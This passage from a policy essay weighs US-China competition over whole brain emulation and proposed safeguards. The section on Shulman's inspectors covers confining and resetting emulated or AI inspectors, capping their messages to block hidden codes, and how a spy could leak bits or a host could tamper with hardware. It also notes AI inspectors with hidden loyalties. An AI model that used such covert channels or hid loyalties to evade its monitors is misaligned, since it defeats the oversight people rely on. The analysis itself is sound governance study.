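The Chinese army has some connection to this research. Beijing's science commission set up the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in 2018 as a framework for cooperation among local universities, the army's Academy of Military Science and others. Kosal and Putney quote a senior Chinese military science official who called hybrid human-machine intelligence "the highest form of future intelligence". Kosal and Putney also found the goals of China's brain project and its army more closely aligned than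 those of their American counterparts. But IARPA had asked American scientists to study the brain for the sake of AI more than a year before China approved its project. Hannas and Chang borrow a phrase from IARPA's announcement to explain what Chinese researchers mean by brain-inspired AI.

China's spending is much harder to judge. Kosal and Putney expected the China Brain Project to receive about $1 billion in total, but they couldn't find out how much it had awarded in grants. Dennis Normile reported in *Science* in 2022 that the project had 5 billion yuan, then about $750 million, for its first five years. Hannas and Chang put the budget of a single brain-research park in Shanghai at $1.5 billion, with another $2.85 billion promised. Perhaps the park's money came from other sources, or included buildings and private investment. These figures are so far apart that American officials couldn't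 match Chinese spending even if they wanted to, and they could easily overestimate it. Hannas and colleagues wanted the United States to monitor Chinese AI research partly to avoid another missile gap.

Investors in the West have also put far more money into brain-inspired AI than into emulation. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing *Wired*, reports that the company is valued at $2.5 billion. The reported $500 million round is more than 140 times the size of Eon's first. Bezos reportedly supplied about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included a venture fund owned by Google's parent company. Flourish says a powerful graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and it hopes to build AI that wastes less. If a partial understanding of the brain turns out to be commercially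 useful, as Benson-Tilsen fears, a company like Flourish has more reason to look for it than anyone trying to copy a person.

Even this competition is minor compared with the larger contest over AI. Hannas and colleagues found that most money and attention, in China as elsewhere, went to training large models on huge amounts of data. Success with that method weakens the case for studying brains to build AI.

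### Who will adopt brain-computer interfaces first?

A brain-computer interface lets a brain and a machine exchange signals. Some are headsets that pick up electrical activity through the scalp, and others are electrodes that surgeons place on or in the brain. Kosal and Putney tried to predict whether the United States or China would be first to use these interfaces widely, in civilian life and in the armed forces.

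They drew up a list of indicators for each country. The American advantages were a stronger system for turning research into products, more money for the national brain project and a larger share of the market, since North America earned about 40% of the world's interface revenue in 2019. The Chinese advantages were a government that can order people to use a technology, closely aligned civilian and military goals, a culture they judged more accepting of data collection, and a larger supply of monkeys, on which researchers test implants before people. China had nearly 300,000 monkeys in breeding colonies, compared with about 40,000 in the United States.

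Kosal and Putney could not calculate how much each indicator matters, because they had only two countries to compare and the outcome was not yet known, so they looked for early signs of use. They found media reports that Chinese state-owned power and railway companies used headsets to monitor workers' attention or sleepiness, but no similar reports about American employers. They concluded that China's advantages were the better predictors and that China would probably adopt interfaces first in both sectors.

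A few news stories about headsets in workplaces are weak support for a forecast about armies. A state company can make its staff wear headsets that don't work, and Kosal and Putney themselves doubted that these worked well. They also warned that information from China was limited and possibly unreliable, and that better information might change their conclusion.

Events since 2022 only partly fit their forecast. In 2025, seven Chinese government bodies published a plan for technical breakthroughs in interfaces by 2027 and internationally influential companies by 2030, the kind of coordinated push Kosal and Putney expected. In the United States, more of the push has come from private investors. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion in funding and commitments for 31 selected interface companies, including $1.24 billion for Elon Musk's Neuralink. Public grants are much smaller.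 Princeton Engineering's *Initiative to develop brain-computer interfaces receives $15 million in federal funding* (2026) announced one in December from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency.

None of this shows who would lead in emulation. Giving a drone pilot a brain interface doesn't let the air force copy the pilot, as emulation could. Kosal and Putney cite a survey in which 69% of Americans were worried about brain implants for enhancement. That could slow interface sales considerably, but an emulation project needs only a few volunteers. Monkey research might also matter less if researchers can go straight from emulating mice to emulating people.

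Interfaces could still contribute to emulation, because better electrodes would help scientists record living neurons. But most interfaces need only enough signals to move a cursor or produce speech, so a company can succeed without learning how the rest of the brain works.

### American export controls

The United States has reacted to Chinese brain research mainly by restricting trade. In November 2018, the Commerce Department asked which emerging technologies it should place under export controls. Its list included brain-computer interfaces and gave "brain modelling" as an example of AI. In October 2021, it asked for comments on brain-computer interfaces specifically, including whether controls would hurt American companies.

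That December, the department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes. It accused them of using biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including "purported brain-control weaponry", but published no details of any such weapon. The academy is part of the Academy of Military Science, which takes part in the Beijing brain institute. In January 2025, the department also restricted exports of some advanced instruments for analysing cells and proteins, partly because it was worried about their military use in brain-machine interfaces.

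These measures don't target whole brain emulation, and American controls on AI chips would probably hinder a Chinese emulation project more than any of them would. The United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China since 2022 to slow Chinese AI and supercomputing. An emulation would need a great many of these chips.

The restrictions could nevertheless start a security dilemma. American officials may see them as a way to keep tools from the Chinese army, while Chinese officials may see an attempt to hold back their medicine and industry. China's own conduct is just as easy to misread. According to Kosal and Putney, China supplied 60% to 80% of the monkeys used in American laboratories, then stopped exporting them in 2020 because of the pandemic. Kosal and Putney took the halt as a sign that China was willing to limit the supply, but a government worried only about disease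 might have done the same.

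## Measures proposed to reduce the risks

American export controls apply to some peripheral areas of brain science, but no government has announced a policy on whole brain emulation. Proposals for making a race safer come mostly from philosophers, computer scientists and think tanks. They designed some of these proposals for emulation. Others come from policy on AI or neurotechnology (devices that read or alter the nervous system), and not all of these fit a copied brain well.

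### Which technology should come first?

Some researchers have suggested speeding up emulation so that it arrives before advanced AI, because an emulation would start out with a human's values, which nobody knows how to give an AI reliably. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) warns that the world might then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one, first to emulation and then to AI. The design of the human brain limits what an emulation can do, so somebody would probably still build a more capable AI.

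*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists the benefits Bostrom considered and his doubts about them. People understand human minds fairly well but don't know how an emulation would behave after engineers modified it. Emulations might inherit human values, but humans are often unkind, and a copy might be accurate enough to do a job but not to keep the original's values. The transition might also be slower, which would make it easier to control but more likely to end with several rival powers.

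Bostrom expected emulations to make the later move to AI less explosive. Fast emulated researchers would be closer in ability to the new AI, so they would probably find it easier to control. The group leading in emulation would also have a longer lead, and might be able to build AI without a rival close behind. But a longer lead also makes it more tempting to race for emulation, or to attack whoever is ahead.

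Daniel Eth, who co-wrote the four scenarios about cooperation and brain probes, defends developing emulation before AI in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He agrees that the second transition would be more dangerous but thinks emulations would handle it better than humans. If a large team of fast, able emulations couldn't build a safe AI, he argues, humans would be even less likely to. He also expects small errors in an emulation to matter less than small errors in an AI, because brains tolerate minor disturbances and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies.

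Eth and Bostrom agree that neuromorphic AI would be the worst outcome. It would be messier than an AI designed from scratch and would lack the compassion that a faithful copy of a person might keep. Eth therefore wants to speed up emulation only if this doesn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first.

Some invented numbers show how demanding that condition is. Suppose that AI built by humans carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Suppose emulation carries a 10% risk, and AI built with the help of emulations another 15%. The two transitions together then carry a risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, so putting emulation first is safer. Now suppose neuromorphic AI carries a 50% risk, and a push for emulation has a probability p of producing it first. The total risk is

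0.5p + 0.235(1 − p)

which is more than 30% once p is above about 25%. The participants in the 2011 workshop put the chance of neuromorphic AI arriving before emulation at 85%.

Thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire in May 2023 to reconsider speeding up emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives three conditions for this to work: general AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a great deal, and the effort must not create other risks or ethical problems. The first condition now looks doubtful because some forecasters expect AI to beat top experts at nearly everything within a few years. The second also looks doubtful, since Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome told the workshop that a human could be uploaded within five years, but more than three years later nobody has mapped a whole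 mouse brain.

If AI will arrive before emulation even if emulation research speeds up, the choice of which to develop first matters mainly during a halt to AI development. Researchers can still choose the order of work within brain science. Byrnes proposes mapping the brain regions behind human drives before anyone works out how the cortex learns.

### Choosing the first people to scan

Builders may copy the first emulated person many times, so that person's character could matter a great deal. In *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy compare choosing this person to choosing a god, and propose a selection process modelled partly on how NASA chose its first astronauts.

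The project would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65 and make every applicant read about the risks. It would exclude people with serious brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. Project staff and their relatives couldn't apply, because they might feel pressure to volunteer. The remaining applicants would take long tests of personality, values and intelligence, which Feygin and colleagues would make a little tedious to put off the half-hearted. Finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford. This would let the researchers see how finalists behave outside the tests, and give finalists time to change their minds.

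Feygin and colleagues want to scan people who are compassionate and not much interested in power. They would prefer to scan several people from different cultures at once, and suggest a team of AI safety researchers, who could watch for any copy that starts behaving badly.

Nothing would make a defence ministry follow these rules, and it could use the same process to find the most obedient candidate. Eth is more hopeful about the first scans because he thinks more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical. He also thinks public debate would help them get their way, but a secret project would have no such debate. Eth accepts that if emulations become cheap workers, market forces will favour profitable ones over kind ones.

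The rules on consent have a gap as well. Only the volunteer signs a contract with the project, although the emulation has to do the work. Feygin and colleagues ask whether the contract would bind the emulation, and whether the project could ethically shut it down for refusing to work, but don't answer either question. The project could ask every new copy for its own consent. However, a copy that refused would already exist, and someone would have to keep paying for the computer it runs on.

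Shulman also recommended that builders carefully select, test and train the early emulations so that the powerful groups that grew out of them would keep humane values. Bradley and Saad (2025) object in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that testing protects humans but may harm the emulation. Their example is Emma, whom a fictional company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any particular person. The company spends the equivalent of millions of years adjusting her until she can think coherently, then secretly puts her in virtual situations to see whether she is dangerous.

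Bradley and Saad describe ten ethical problems with treating an emulation this way, including deceiving it, making it suffer and wrongfully destroying it. They don't think it's impossible to make such a mind safe without mistreating it, but they conclude that developers should delay building such minds until they have solved these problems. A volunteer could agree in advance to surprise tests, which would partly answer the objection about deception. That consent wouldn't excuse the suffering of early, faulty versions, who may be too confused to agree to anything. A project with a rival close behind is also unlikely to delay for the emulation's sake.

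### Legal protection as a limit on armies

If the law treated an emulation as a person, copying one without permission might count as kidnapping, and deleting one as killing. That would make emulated soldiers much less convenient for an army. Robert Long, a philosopher who spoke at the 2023 workshop, thought emulations were an easy case for moral concern compared with other software, because they are so similar to humans.

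*Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, warns of involuntary cloning and forced simulation. It draws on four rights that the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed for living people: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. A right to mental integrity could be especially useful against military abuse, because it might forbid engineers from editing out a soldier's reluctance to shoot civilians.

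The laws of war may already apply to some extent. Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which include China but not the United States, must check whether each new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), concludes that this duty covers brain-computer interfaces used in war. It would presumably also cover an emulation that steers a missile. But if that emulation is a person, it is also a soldier, with a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders and a right to surrender.

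UNIDIR worries that a captor couldn't tell whether a wounded soldier with a brain implant was still directing an attack. Emulation would complicate surrender further, because one copy could sincerely surrender while a thousand others kept fighting.

Laws that require consent would do little against the kind of army that most worried Shulman, since his superorganism consists of volunteers who accept deletion. A government needs to find only one suitable person, and every copy will start out willing. Lawmakers could instead forbid some uses even if the emulation consents, much as courts won't enforce a contract to become a slave. For example, they could limit how many copies of one person may serve in an army or police force. A country with such a limit might fall behind one without it, so the limit would probably need a treaty with inspectors.

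### A joint international project

Countries that build an emulation together have less reason to race one another. Feygin and colleagues hope that the first emulation will come from a worldwide effort, but they expect a much less diverse group to build it. They say little about how governments would run a worldwide project.

Abraham and colleagues' two-country game shows why sharing might help. In its first example, the winner gets 10, the loser gets 2 and both countries rush. If the winner has to hand over more than 2 of its 10, the gap between winning and losing shrinks enough that each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is. A promise to share would be hard to enforce against a winner with a decisive lead. A joint project is more credible because the partners own the emulation together from the start.

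The closest historical precedent for pooling work on emulation is a failed American proposal, made in June 1946, for an international authority to own or control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would have given up its bombs only after inspections were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the two sides never agreed. Countries might find it easier to pool their work on emulation now, while none of them has an emulation to give up, but they also have less reason to do so.

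A joint project could also make the race more dangerous if it broke up. Every partner would leave with the same methods and perhaps a copy of the same scan, so they would be almost level. *Racing to the Precipice* identifies this as the most dangerous position for hostile teams. The partners could reduce this risk by dividing the work so that no country had all of it, with the microscopes in one place, the computers in another and the encryption key split between them. That would slow the project, which would help any rival outside it.

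### Shulman's inspectors

Treaties on dangerous technology often fail because inspectors learn secrets. A country that lets foreigners search its laboratories for forbidden emulations may also show them its best weapons. Shulman proposed a way around this, using emulations as the inspectors:

1. Each government supplies copies of an emulation it trusts. The copies work in joint teams, so every team includes a member loyal to each government.
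2. The team runs inside a program that protects it from tampering. The program is open source, so every government can read the code. All of them can also check the video and other sensory data that the team receives.
3. The team watches and tests people and emulations in each country for violations. Each member has its own way of raising an alarm, so the others can't silence it.
4. The team can send only short, public messages, which leave little room for hidden codes.
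5. At regular intervals, the operators reset the inspectors to their saved state. The inspectors forget what they have seen and carry nothing home.

The limit on messages could make it harder for an inspector to pass on secrets. Specifying the location of a missile silo anywhere on Earth to within about 10 metres takes about 43 bits. An inspector who can choose from 100 agreed phrases sends less than 7 bits per message, so a spy would need seven messages. If the only messages are "violation" and "no violation", the spy would need 43, and about half would be false alarms that the whole world could see.

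The host country's computers are a weak point. Reading the program's code doesn't help if somebody has tampered with the chips that run it, and Eckersley doubted that present hardware is secure. A host that broke into the machine could copy the emulated foreign inspectors and interrogate them. The parties could run the inspectors on hardware they had built and guarded together, though each would still worry about what the others had put in it. Resetting the inspectors after each visit is also a problem, because they can't notice a laboratory slowly growing if they forget their earlier visits.

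The scheme could also be dangerous if it succeeded. Shulman imagined monitoring every citizen in the world and thought that the system could grow into a singleton. He saw this as a way to prevent ruinous competition between emulations, but such a system would also suit the kind of permanent dictatorship he feared.

The scheme's main limitation is that it needs working emulations that their governments trust, so it can't govern the race to build the first one. Even after one exists, a country without emulations would have no inspectors of its own on the teams and would have to trust its rival's or go without inspections.

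AI agents might be able to do part of this job sooner, since their operators can already copy, confine and reset them. Two governments could each supply an AI model and let the pair inspect a data centre. But each would need to be sure that its model had no hidden loyalties or weaknesses that the other side could exploit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that developers have little or no understanding of how such systems work. Governments might trust AI inspectors with less sensitive tasks, such as counting microscopes, before trusting them with military secrets.

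### What humans could check before the first emulation

Until then, human inspectors would have to look for the equipment and materials that an emulation project needs, which would be easier for some methods than for others. A project that bought 16,000 research microscopes would be easy to notice, because makers sell so few. But at the 2023 workshop, Logan Collins of Washington University suggested that a single beamline at a synchrotron, a building-sized source of intense X-rays, might image a specially prepared human brain in about a year. He acknowledged that getting images sharp enough to trace neurons might take longer. The locations of the world's synchrotrons are known, so inspectors could visit them and ask for their records. Even so, disguising the use of one beamline would be much easier than hiding thousands of microscopes.

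An uncompressed scan of a human brain at 10 nanometres would fill at least an eighth of all the digital storage that existed in 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues' figures. Inspectors could therefore look for very large purchases of storage, but a project could avoid these by compressing the images or deleting each batch after tracing the neurons in it.

Computing centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could find most of those big enough to run an emulation. It is harder to tell whether a centre is running one, since an AI company might own the same chips. Michael Andregg, whose company Fathom Radiant works on computer hardware, told the workshop that estimates of the computing needs of emulation often overlook the communication between neurons. Unusually heavy spending on network equipment might therefore be a clue, though AI companies buy a lot of it too.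 Andregg also expected the computing needs of emulation to fall within five to ten years, so a treaty that sets a fixed limit on computing power would gradually become easier to evade.

Neuroscience would be the hardest part to police. Experiments on how neurons learn look the same whether they are meant to treat dementia or to build an emulation, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows that a ban can be secretly broken when forbidden work resembles medicine and nobody inspects it. Exchanging scientists and routinely publishing research would help, but neither would expose someone determined to cheat.

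A treaty might work best if it focused on human tissue. The largest synapse-level map of human brain tissue covers less than a millionth of the brain, so governments could require notice of any much larger map while exempting work on flies and mice. This wouldn't slow most medical research and would warn outsiders before the last step, but a country could still learn nearly everything else it needed from animals.

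### Borrowed from AI policy: a halt, or threats of sabotage

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to build an "Off Switch" for AI, a set of laws, institutions and technical tools for monitoring AI chips and stopping dangerous work if governments decide to. They expect governments will eventually need it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI that might last for decades.

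They compare this plan with three alternatives, and rate the dangers of each:

| Course | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

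These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements about AI. The concern about war also applies fairly well to emulation. A monitored halt would let each country see that the other had stopped, which Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests is essential for mutual restraint.

A halt that applies only to AI leaves emulation legal. In Bradley and Saad's story, governments ban larger AI models after a series of disasters in the 2030s, and by 2080 companies see emulation as the most promising legal route to general intelligence. A rule that limits only AI training would also fail to cover emulation, because a project builds its emulation from a scan and may never carry out a large training run.

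Governments could close this gap by limiting how much computing power anyone uses for any advanced mind, whatever its origin. The first emulations would be hard to run under a strict limit because each would need 10,000 to 40,000 powerful chips. But a halt that also forbids emulation might be harder to maintain, because it would leave countries with no legal way to get more thinking done. Barnett and Scher themselves say a halt would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy.

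Threats of sabotage need less cooperation, but they work only if countries can see what their rivals are doing and disrupt it. Barnett and Scher think countries can probably do both with AI while it depends on many thousands of advanced chips. Emulation research, however, is spread over many small laboratories and looks like ordinary biology. A saboteur could destroy the microscopes, but a finished scan might survive on hard drives elsewhere.

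### Borrowed from neurotechnology law

In November 2025, all 194 of UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can base national policies on. The Canadian, German and British commissions for UNESCO summarised it in a brochure. The Recommendation promotes peaceful uses, rejects any coercion to use neurotechnology and calls for common cybersecurity standards. Under the Recommendation, employers must get workers' free consent before using neurotechnology on them, and states should require explicit permission, or some other legal basis, before anyone collects or shares neural data.

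Neural data here includes information about the structure of the nervous system, so it should cover a connectome. A project that scanned someone without permission would go against the Recommendation. It is much less clear whether the guidance protects the resulting emulation. The brochure doesn't mention emulation, and UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) covered only humans. The draft did warn of "profound ethical challenges and threats" from military and security uses, but its paragraph on them only asked everyone to act responsibly. UNIDIR finds that international efforts to govern neurotechnology have not yet dealt with its military use.

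Some national and state laws protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information obtained from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered an American company to delete the brain data its headset had collected from a former senator. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024.

These laws fit emulation poorly because legislators wrote them with headsets and implants in mind. Colorado and California define neural data as measurements of the nervous system's activity. Current brain-mapping methods use dead tissue, which has structure but no activity. Privacy law often doesn't protect the dead either, and the European Union's main data protection law explicitly excludes them. A company could therefore obey many of today's rules while scanning a dead person's brain, and would then face few specific limits on what it did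 with the copy.

The Observer Research Foundation wants India to treat neural data as a special category in privacy law, set security standards for it and audit the algorithms that use it. It compares collecting brain data to the way spies store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, since better methods might reconstruct more of a person's mind from the same data. No present recording holds enough information for an emulation, but a well-preserved brain might. That is a good reason to settle the rules on consent before anyone can run an emulation, and such rules would be useful even if no race begins. They would do little to restrain an army, since governments often exempt national security from privacy laws.

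| Measure | Harm it addresses | Main weakness | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation before AI | Unsafe AI | Could produce neuromorphic AI, or two dangerous transitions | AI is far ahead |
| Rules for choosing and testing the first people | Cruel or power-hungry emulations, forced scans | A secret project can ignore them, and tests may harm the emulation | Academic proposals |
| Legal protection of emulations | Military use, abuse of copies | A government can copy someone who consents to everything | No specific law |
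| Joint international project | Haste, first strikes | Leaves partners level if it breaks up | No project |
| Shulman's inspectors | Cheating on treaties | Need trusted emulations and secure hardware | Impossible for now |
| Checks on scanners, human tissue and computers | Secrecy, false alarms | The neuroscience looks like medicine | No treaty requires them for emulation |
| Halt on AI, extended to emulation | Haste, war, loss of control | Hard to agree and keep, with a loophole if it leaves out emulation | Proposed for AI only |
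| Threats of sabotage | A rival's decisive lead | Could start a war | Discussed for AI |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Misuse of brain data, coercion | Not binding, with little on armies | Adopted in November 2025 |
| Neurorights and neural privacy laws | Misuse of brain data | Often miss dead tissue and say nothing of copies | In force in Chile and some American states |
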